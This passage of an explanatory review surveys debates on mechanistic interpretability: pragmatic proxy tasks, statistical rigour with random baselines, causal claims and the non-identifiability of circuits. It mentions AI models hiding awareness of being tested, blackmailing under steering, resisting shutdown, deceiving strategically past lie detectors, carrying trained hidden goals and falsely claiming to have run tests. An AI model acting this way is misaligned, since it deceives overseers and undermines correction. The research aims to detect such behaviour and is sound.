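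The second of these reasons also affects DeepMind's procedure. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's confusion was visible in the text. If models write down less of their reasoning, this simple method will fail more often, and researchers who follow the rule about adding complexity will have to go back to studying the activations.

One of Anthropic's newer methods trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers used it in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where it turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also gave it to AI agents investigating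 a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents outperformed the baselines.

Anthropic's move isn't evidence that full reverse engineering is impossible. The reasons above concern what safety teams need soon, and a long-term project can be feasible and still lose priority to an urgent one. DeepMind's and Anthropic's verdicts also aren't independent, since DeepMind's post used the Sonnet result as its main example and thanked Lindsey for his feedback. Opinion was also moving in the other direction. Less than two months before Anthropic's update, some readers of Cammarata's essay on clean neurons were calling mechanistic interpretability "all but solved", according to TheZvi's *I Can See Everything*.

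DeepMind's team gives disappointing progress as one reason it changed course. SAEs still leave a substantial error, and when researchers ablate one component of a network, others often compensate. If a component contributes 10 units to an output and others make up 7 of them after its removal, the ablation shows a drop of only 3 and understates what the component normally does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says more time and investment might overcome these obstacles, and calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several. Nanda is more pessimistic elsewhere. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

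### Whether neurons and circuits are the wrong level

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that researchers who start from neurons and circuits are studying complex systems at the wrong level. A weather forecaster works with pressure and temperature, and would not forecast better by following individual molecules of air. Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise start with high-level representations, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty. Researchers can look for such a pattern by comparing activations from honest and dishonest answers, then use it to monitor or steer the model.

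The vector that Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet came from a comparison of this kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree with DeepMind's team that researchers can do useful work without a complete account of the mechanism. Both groups are willing to use a direction in the activations without knowing which circuits produce it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with DeepMind's team about why low-level work has fallen short. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute it to the nature of complex systems, so they would expect more work of the same kind to keep disappointing. DeepMind's team has no such theory, but it suggests in a footnote to the post that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability has so far succeeded on the legible part. The team would also keep using SAEs to find things that nobody was looking for. If a circuit-level method beat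 high-level directions on an important task, the team would welcome the result, but it would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's explanation.

Complexity alone doesn't show that the low level is the wrong one for explaining a system. The human body is complex too, and a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin explains sickle-cell disease. The best level may depend on the question, as it does in medicine. Gao argues that finding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. This argument is strongest where two different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour.

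High-level explanations are shorter and easier to try out, but they don't provide ground truth either. A direction found by comparing honest and dishonest answers might be mislabelled, just as the "Texas" direction might. It could represent something else that differs between the examples, such as how confident the model sounds, so researchers still have to test whether the label is right.

### When a proxy drifts from the aim

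A well-known weakness of judging explanations by tasks is that a measure people optimise tends to stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Suppose the model makes such an admission in 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 lies. The detector would score 90%, but it would catch none of the lies of a model that deceives people strategically and never admits it. Researchers could raise the score to 95% by making the detector recognise more ways of phrasing an admission, but they would be no closer to catching that model.

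The team's answer is that researchers should keep challenging their own proxy by asking how it could diverge from the aim, testing on different data, and changing or replacing the task when it stops tracking the aim. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, replies that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped working, and asks who should check, when, and how. Who checks matters because people who have spent months improving a score are poorly placed to notice that it has become meaningless.

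The post says that rigour comes partly from combining evidence from several sources, though it doesn't tell researchers to run several proxies at once. Doing so would help, but only if the proxies are likely to fail in different ways. Three lie-detection benchmarks built from the same kind of confession would all reward the same bad detector. A better set might include lies that a model tells without being asked to, such as falsely claiming to have run tests, along with cases in which it is honestly mistaken.

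Researchers can also leave one measurement out of the optimisation. In the Sonnet work, it made sense to adjust the steering until the model no longer recognised the tests, but not until it misbehaved, because the rate of misbehaviour was what the team wanted to measure. They still had to choose between vectors, as several stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have removed only the mention and left the awareness, or a model that really believed it wasn't in a test might not resort to blackmail. Choosing whichever vector produced the most blackmail would have assumed the answer, so the team had to investigate further.

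### When a method works for the wrong reason

A method can also succeed at a task for reasons that its users misunderstand. The DeepMind team cites a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The second group had a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents used to train the goal. Some of the approaches that found the goal therefore amounted to a sophisticated search of the documents, which the DeepMind team doubts would work on a real case.

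People who use a method only in the conditions where it was tested may not need to know why it works. But the pragmatists want methods that will work on future models, which will differ from current ones in ways that nobody can list yet. To judge whether a method will work on those models, they need at least a rough explanation of why it works and what it depends on, though not a complete mechanism.

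The pragmatists reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher can use the explanation to derive a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. Some of the same researchers had earlier claimed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and it did. This is good evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but the result would be much the same whether the direction represents the decision to refuse or a judgement that the request is harmful. Researchers would need to test a case where these two interpretations predict different results.

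*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this emphasis on tasks will probably crowd out understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but critics compare interpretability research with methods that don't require it. Work then survives if it beats those methods, even if it explains little. The essay cites Anthropic's translations of activations into words as work that fails by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be made up.

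DeepMind's post partly anticipates this objection. It treats new methods and new insights as different kinds of contribution, and asks for a thorough comparison with simpler methods mainly for the first. In one project its authors supervised, researchers suspected that training a model to reason had mostly taught it when to use skills it already had, such as going back to correct a mistake. They let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports the idea even if the hybrid isn't the best system available. But the post also says that interpretability's contributions to safety are mostly new methods, so in practice much of the work will still be judged by comparison with simpler tools.

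### Discoveries that have no task in advance

In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be used for. The team replies that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but accept that some researchers should do it. They also think the field does too much of it now, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

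Their compromise is to let researchers follow their curiosity for a period set in advance, starting with something likely to matter, such as a real model that has behaved badly. The team itself aims for two weeks. At the end, researchers look for a task that could show whether they have found anything, which they may think of only after seeing the result. If they can't find one, they should try another approach or another project. They may extend the period once, with a new deadline, and the team allows longer periods for inherently slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

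One project that fits this pattern began as a study of hallucinations, a model's confident false statements. Using SAEs, the researchers came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. By steering with those features, they could make the model invent facts where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. They couldn't have chosen this test in advance, because they didn't know the features existed.

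Another of the post's examples fits less well. A project that Lindsey supervised began with a vague question about what "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent the character. They came up with tasks only after that, such as testing whether fixing the direction at a high value makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. DeepMind's own limit is two weeks plus one extension of the same length, so it could have ended the project before the researchers found anything. The post concedes that looking for proxy tasks from the start might have led nowhere. It says Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and advises most other researchers not to follow the team's example.

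That advice depends on how researchers currently divide their time, which is uncertain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability. The DeepMind team believes most of the field still prefers curiosity-driven basic science, but finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse engineering.

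## The case for treating explanations as statistical inferences

Researchers need to know how far they can trust a result, whether they want the full mechanism or useful tools. On the third view, explanations are statistical inferences, and published claims often go further than their evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports this view by showing what standard analyses find in a system with nothing to explain.

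The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out parts of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on noise will produce about 500 false alarms.

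### Finding sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Some of these components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the usual 5% threshold. A simple probe trained on a layer's activations also had some success predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not seen.

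Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher who ran 240 tests would accept only results with p-values below about 0.02%. The researchers deliberately left the correction out to show what a careless analysis produces. The probe, by contrast, can pick up real information. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence keeps some information about its words, and "terrible" is a good sign of a bad review. But the probe's success would not show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

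To catch this mistake, the researchers compare a trained model with randomised copies instead of with guessing. They run the whole analysis on the trained model and on $B$ copies, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random copies, a result passes at the 5% level only if four copies or fewer match it. On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer passed this test. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might confirm that advantage.

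Only BERT's middle layers passed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the vectors that BERT looks up for each token, and the comparison shows how much the trained layers add.

A third experiment tested a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers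 add to the geographic information in the token vectors, but by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility. One is estimation error, the part of a result that would change with another sample, random seed or setting. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Failing to correct for multiple tests is also a problem of estimation error.

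Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, however much data researchers collect. For example, Goodfire claims that Llama places numbers around a circle. If so, an explanation that allows only one direction captures only one of the circle's two dimensions.

An explanation is non-identifiable when incompatible alternatives fit the evidence equally well. For example, two attention steps might each produce the right answer alone, so a circuit containing either one would reproduce the behaviour. The last problem arises when researchers claim something other than what they measured, as when they report a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

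Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many of the mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind doesn't help. For probes and SAEs, it recommends narrowing the class of explanations researchers will accept. Circuits are usually non-identifiable because a network has several ways to produce the same output, so for them it recommends a wider range of interventions.

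### Choosing an explanation by the questions it answers

The paper's framework treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. To define the task, researchers specify:

- a distribution $\mu$ over questions, such as "what would the network output if we set this activation to zero?";
- a class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes;
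- a measure $D$ of the error between the surrogate's answer and the network's.

The score of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's answer to question $q$ on the inputs under study and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's. If the lowest achievable error is still high, the allowed class is misspecified. If several explanations reach the lowest error, the task is non-identifiable and researchers should report all of them.

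In circuit discovery, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the possible subgraphs of the network. The usual test ablates everything outside a candidate circuit, and $D$ measures how much the output probabilities change. The paper applies this test to a network small enough to check by hand. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit leaves the output unchanged because the other still copies $X$. The test therefore gives a perfect score to $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both together.

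The paper then adds questions about what happens when someone forces a unit to a particular value. Forcing $B$ to 1 makes the network output 1 every time, but a circuit with only $A$ in it still outputs $X$. If $X$ is 0 half the time, and the ordinary output and the four possible forced values count equally, the average errors are:

| Circuit | Usual test only | With forced values added |
|---|---|---|
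| $A$ alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Only the full circuit passes the wider test. Preferring the smallest circuit, which many researchers would find natural, rules out the full circuit and leaves the other two tied. Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations, so asking fewer can't make a task identifiable. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

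Under this framework, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but they are expected to publish the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. The framework is also compatible with Gao's goal of recovering the real mechanism, because someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

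### What decoding, intervening and counterfactuals can support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of evidence each needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence on one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses some requests.

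On the lowest rung, a researcher finds that a layer's activations $h$ predict whether the model refuses ($y$), so that $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both $h$ and the refusal.

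On the second rung, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$ with the usual refusal rate. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. But this doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because another part of the model might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

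The top rung concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak works, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim only about that run.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers can rarely reach the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which concerns counterfactuals. They take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and ask what the model would have written if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". To answer this with Pearl's method, a researcher infers the background factors behind the original run, makes the change, and recomputes the output with those factors held fixed. They think activation patching only makes the change, because it lacks a causal model of the rest of the system.

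Requiring an extra causal model seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A transformer's output probabilities depend only on its weights and the prompt, and researchers have both, so they can rerun the prompt with changed activations and observe the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* already treats the network's computation as a causal model. The extra model is needed when a claim is about a concept. To say that a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers have to know which activations amount to recognising harm and what else would have changed with them. Joshi and colleagues list as unsolved the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

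### How often claims go too far

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 placed each paper's method and the wording of each claim on the ladder, with human oversight. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. Typically, a paper described an activation patching result as "the circuit".

The figure depends heavily on how one reads the words. It drops to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases. When seven language models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The audit also counted "may encode" as "encodes". It put "encodes" on the top rung, although the checklist at the end of the paper puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest rung. An audit that followed the checklist would find fewer gaps. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how readers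 could misunderstand a claim, and that the result is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

In a smaller audit, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined 10 papers and then had two people code 30. None had a section setting out the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a cause, and many offered scores such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation as support for a causal claim. The exact counts again varied with the coding rules. Papers may state their assumptions without giving them a section, so the reliance on scores is more worrying than the missing sections.

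### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Joshi and colleagues ask for much the same information in a paper:

- what quantity the researchers measured, and on which model and inputs;
- whether the claim is about association, intervention or something stronger, and whether the method can support it;
- which other explanations the evidence leaves open;
- how the result changes with different prompts, seeds or ways of ablating;
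- where the claim applies and where it stops.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting the remaining error, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with random computation. Joshi and colleagues add that if a claim is on a higher rung than the method, researchers should run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. Lin and Liu ask researchers to test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

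Under these rules, researchers who claim that layer 12 encodes refusal would also report their measurements and the limits of their tests. In an invented example, they might report that a probe on layer 12 predicts refusal for 90% of 1,000 English prompts, against an average of 78% on 100 randomised copies of the model. They might add that replacing the layer's activations lowers the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of six, and that they did not test other languages or rule out other layers. With real figures like these, a reader could judge how much the model had learned and how far the claim extends.

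### The cost and the choice of a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these checks need not take much time or computing power, because several of them, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, need only one extra run of the model, and researchers can resample activations they have already stored. Twenty random comparisons are enough to reach the 5% level, because the smallest possible value of $\hat p$ is then 1/21.

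Twenty comparisons are enough only if all of them score below the real model and the researcher runs a single test. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction would need 239. That is practical for a probe, which trains in seconds, but much less so for an SAE if each randomised model needs its own.

Choosing the random comparison is also hard, because different baselines rule out different explanations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines whether the structure that probes find in a transformer is already present in fixed word vectors. The study removes the part of the activations that those vectors predict and runs the probes again. One baseline removes a random part of the same size, to check whether any removal that large would have the same effect. Another repeats the real removal with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items, to check whether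 the result is an artefact of the fitting procedure.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that untrained transformers predict some tokens far more often than others, in a pattern that depends on the random seed, and that this bias persists through training. Randomly initialized copies of a model made with new seeds would have different biases. Researchers who compare the trained model with these copies could therefore mistake something it had from the start for an effect of training.

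### Whether the field is ready for this

Some researchers would prefer to develop better methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. The general tools are less advanced than this answer suggests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It describes methods for correcting tests across thousands of neurons as possible future work for statisticians. There is no agreed way to compute a confidence set of circuits, so a demand for one is hard to meet.

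Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability is unlikely to develop as deep learning did, with methods first and theory later. Deep learning had a clear signal of progress because its predictions kept improving, and they see no such signal for explanations. They used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three major conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing new methods and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

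They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, but 26 had found explanations at least moderately helpful. The second figure relies on the judgement of people who often had no way to tell whether an explanation was right, which weakens it as a pragmatic reason to carry on. Most respondents used methods that score the importance of inputs, so the survey provides little evidence about circuits or SAEs.

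*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatists' interest in usefulness, but points out that a benchmark without a random baseline or a measure of uncertainty can also produce false discoveries. Joshi and colleagues go further in their reply to Nanda's team, arguing that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real aim. They claim that their approach can predict which changes in the data will make a method fail, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested such predictions in advance.

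Exploration is the main exception to the proposed rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that its framework is not meant for work that generates hypotheses, or for studies of what users understand. In practice, exploration can easily turn into testing. A researcher may scan hundreds of candidate circuits, adjust the best one, check its score after each batch of prompts and stop when the score looks good. By then an ordinary confidence interval is too optimistic, because it assumes the circuit and sample size were fixed beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes measures of uncertainty that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops. A simpler precaution is to explore on one set of prompts and test the chosen circuit once on another.

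## Whether a behaviour has one correct explanation

A circuit that passes a fair test on fresh prompts may have a rival that would pass it too. A function small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two programs that compute it:

$$P=(A \text{ or } B)\text{ and not }(A \text{ and } B),\qquad Q=(A \text{ and not } B)\text{ or }(B \text{ and not } A).$$

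Each program first works out the two intermediate values in brackets and then combines them.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Output of P | A and not B | B and not A | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q give the same outputs on all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour. Someone who can change the program's internal values can tell them apart by setting the second intermediate value to 1. P then returns 0 for every input, because its last step can return 1 only when "A and B" is false, while Q returns 1 for every input.

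This is easy because each program has labelled intermediate values. In a neural network, researchers have to decide which unit holds a value and which activations count as 1. Suppose a unit computes A + B, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. With a cut-off of 0.5 the unit computes "A or B", with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes "A and B", and both descriptions are accurate.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

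In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on XOR. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for explanations in the two usual ways, starting either from a circuit or from a candidate program.

Starting from circuits, they tested every possible subnetwork by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as logic gates, by giving every neuron a cut-off and a gate that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, 45,543 in total.

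Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate programs and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each program's intermediate values. They judged each assignment of neurons to values by its interchange intervention accuracy. To measure this, researchers replace the activations of the neurons assigned to an intermediate value with those from a run on another input, make the same swap in the program, and check whether the two outputs agree. For example, if they run P on A = 0 and B = 1 but take "A and B" from a run in which both inputs are 1, P's output changes from 1 to 0, and the network's output should change too. XOR has 16 pairs of inputs, and Méloux and colleagues accepted only assignments that matched on all of them. Even after they left out assignments that a broader one already covered, 159 passed, including some for each program.

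These totals overstate the disagreement. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. Many of the readings are also nearly the same. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network, and they come from only six ways of placing the cut-offs. Readings with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same value on every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of signals that never occurs. For example, one neuron receives the signals "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". The second is never true when the first is false, so computing "at least one of these is true" gives the same result as copying the first signal.

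The six placements do differ in a real way. In three of them, one neuron in the first layer signals "not both" and its neighbour signals "neither", while in the other three the two neurons swap roles. Moving the first neuron's cut-off from -0.003 to 0.321 changes its role, just as the unit that computes A + B can be an "or" or an "and" depending on where its cut-off is set.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from programs. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one way to assign a program to neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from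 ones, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did on the training images.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to language models. Four possible inputs constrain an explanation very little. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which should rule out many alternative explanations, but it also has far more components in which alternatives can be found. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

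### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In the XOR search, each intermediate value belonged to particular neurons. Language models probably spread such values over many neurons, so researchers often first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations from two runs, they compute $\phi(h_1)$, replace some of its coordinates with those of $\phi(h_2)$, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the model. They train the map so that the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

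Most researchers use a linear map, which in practice is little more than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, which is true of text;
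- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's intermediate values in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces distinct activations, the new coordinates can record exactly which inputs went into the swap. Converting back can then work like a lookup table, which finds the answer the algorithm would give and returns an activation that makes the network output it. In that case the map implements the algorithm, rather than the network.

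The proof doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found much the same in experiments. They gave Pythia models of several sizes prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names and uses it to pick the right one. With a flexible map, it aligned almost perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were random. It also aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million weights, which never learned the task.

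The maps had low accuracy on test prompts with names that were not in their training data, as one would expect from a lookup table. On a different task, even a flexible map could not align an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, and its accuracy stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they trained.

Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This is some evidence that the model stores the order of the names linearly, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally. A linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a simple map may supply part of the answer.

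### When another part of the model takes over

A language model may also have several ways to produce the same output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a Google DeepMind model with seven billion weights. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

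For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done, even though an ablation may also disrupt the layers that follow. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention step in layer 18, and the attention step in layer 20 then contributed more than before. Some late MLP steps, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

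McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple equation. Let $u$ be the input, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x,u),$$

where $x$ normally equals $u$. The backup $f$ is 0 when $x=u$, and $u$ otherwise. If $u=5$, then $x$ supplies 5 and the backup supplies nothing. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the backup supplies 5. The output is 5 both times, so the ablation suggests that $x$ does nothing, although it supplied the whole output on the normal run.

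Redundancy also affects tests of circuits. If researchers ablate everything except the backup, the output is still correct, so a circuit that does nothing on a normal run gets a perfect score. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates after an ablation. These seem to answer two different questions. On a normal run, $x$ did in fact produce the output, but the output didn't depend on $x$, because the backup would have produced it anyway. Redundancy doesn't by itself show that one question has two correct answers, but researchers need to say which question their circuit is meant to answer.

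### A patch that works through an unused path

Sometimes an intervention creates the effect it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the three hidden units have the values $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. The first unit changes with the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third passes the input to the output.

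Suppose the network is processing the input 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run on the input 5. Take only the first two units, so that the activations are points in a plane, $(1,0)$ and $(5,0)$. The researcher can patch along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which means replacing only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

$$(1,0)+\frac{5-1}{\sqrt2}\,v=(1,0)+(2,2)=(3,2).$$

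The third unit is still 1, so the output is $2\times2+1=5$, exactly as if the input had been 5. Patching the same two units in full has no effect:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal works because it combines the first unit's response to the input with the second unit's influence on the output. On a normal run, no signal passes between the two units.

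Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about Juana and Kristi. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encoded the order of the names, although an earlier study had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. This fell to 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. For comparison, they patched a direction they found in the residual stream. This removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Patching still removed 127.5% when they cut down this direction in a similar way, and patching the whole residual stream removed 123.6%.

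Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard such cases as facts about the geometry of a model's representations, which a good method should be able to find. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects directions that everyone accepts. They apply the test to the third unit of the copying network. The part of that unit's direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test.

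That result depends on the length of the vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, gives an output of 5, and the third unit passes. But the diagonal also passes, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. Without rescaling, both directions lose most of their effect. The test therefore can't distinguish them in the toy network, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer could make the two directions swap roles. They rely more on GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other parts of the model.

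Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, since their own work on another model reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both sides could accept that the MLP direction is a poor account of how GPT-2 tracks the names. They disagree about whether the method was misleading or simply failed, with the low score indicating the failure.

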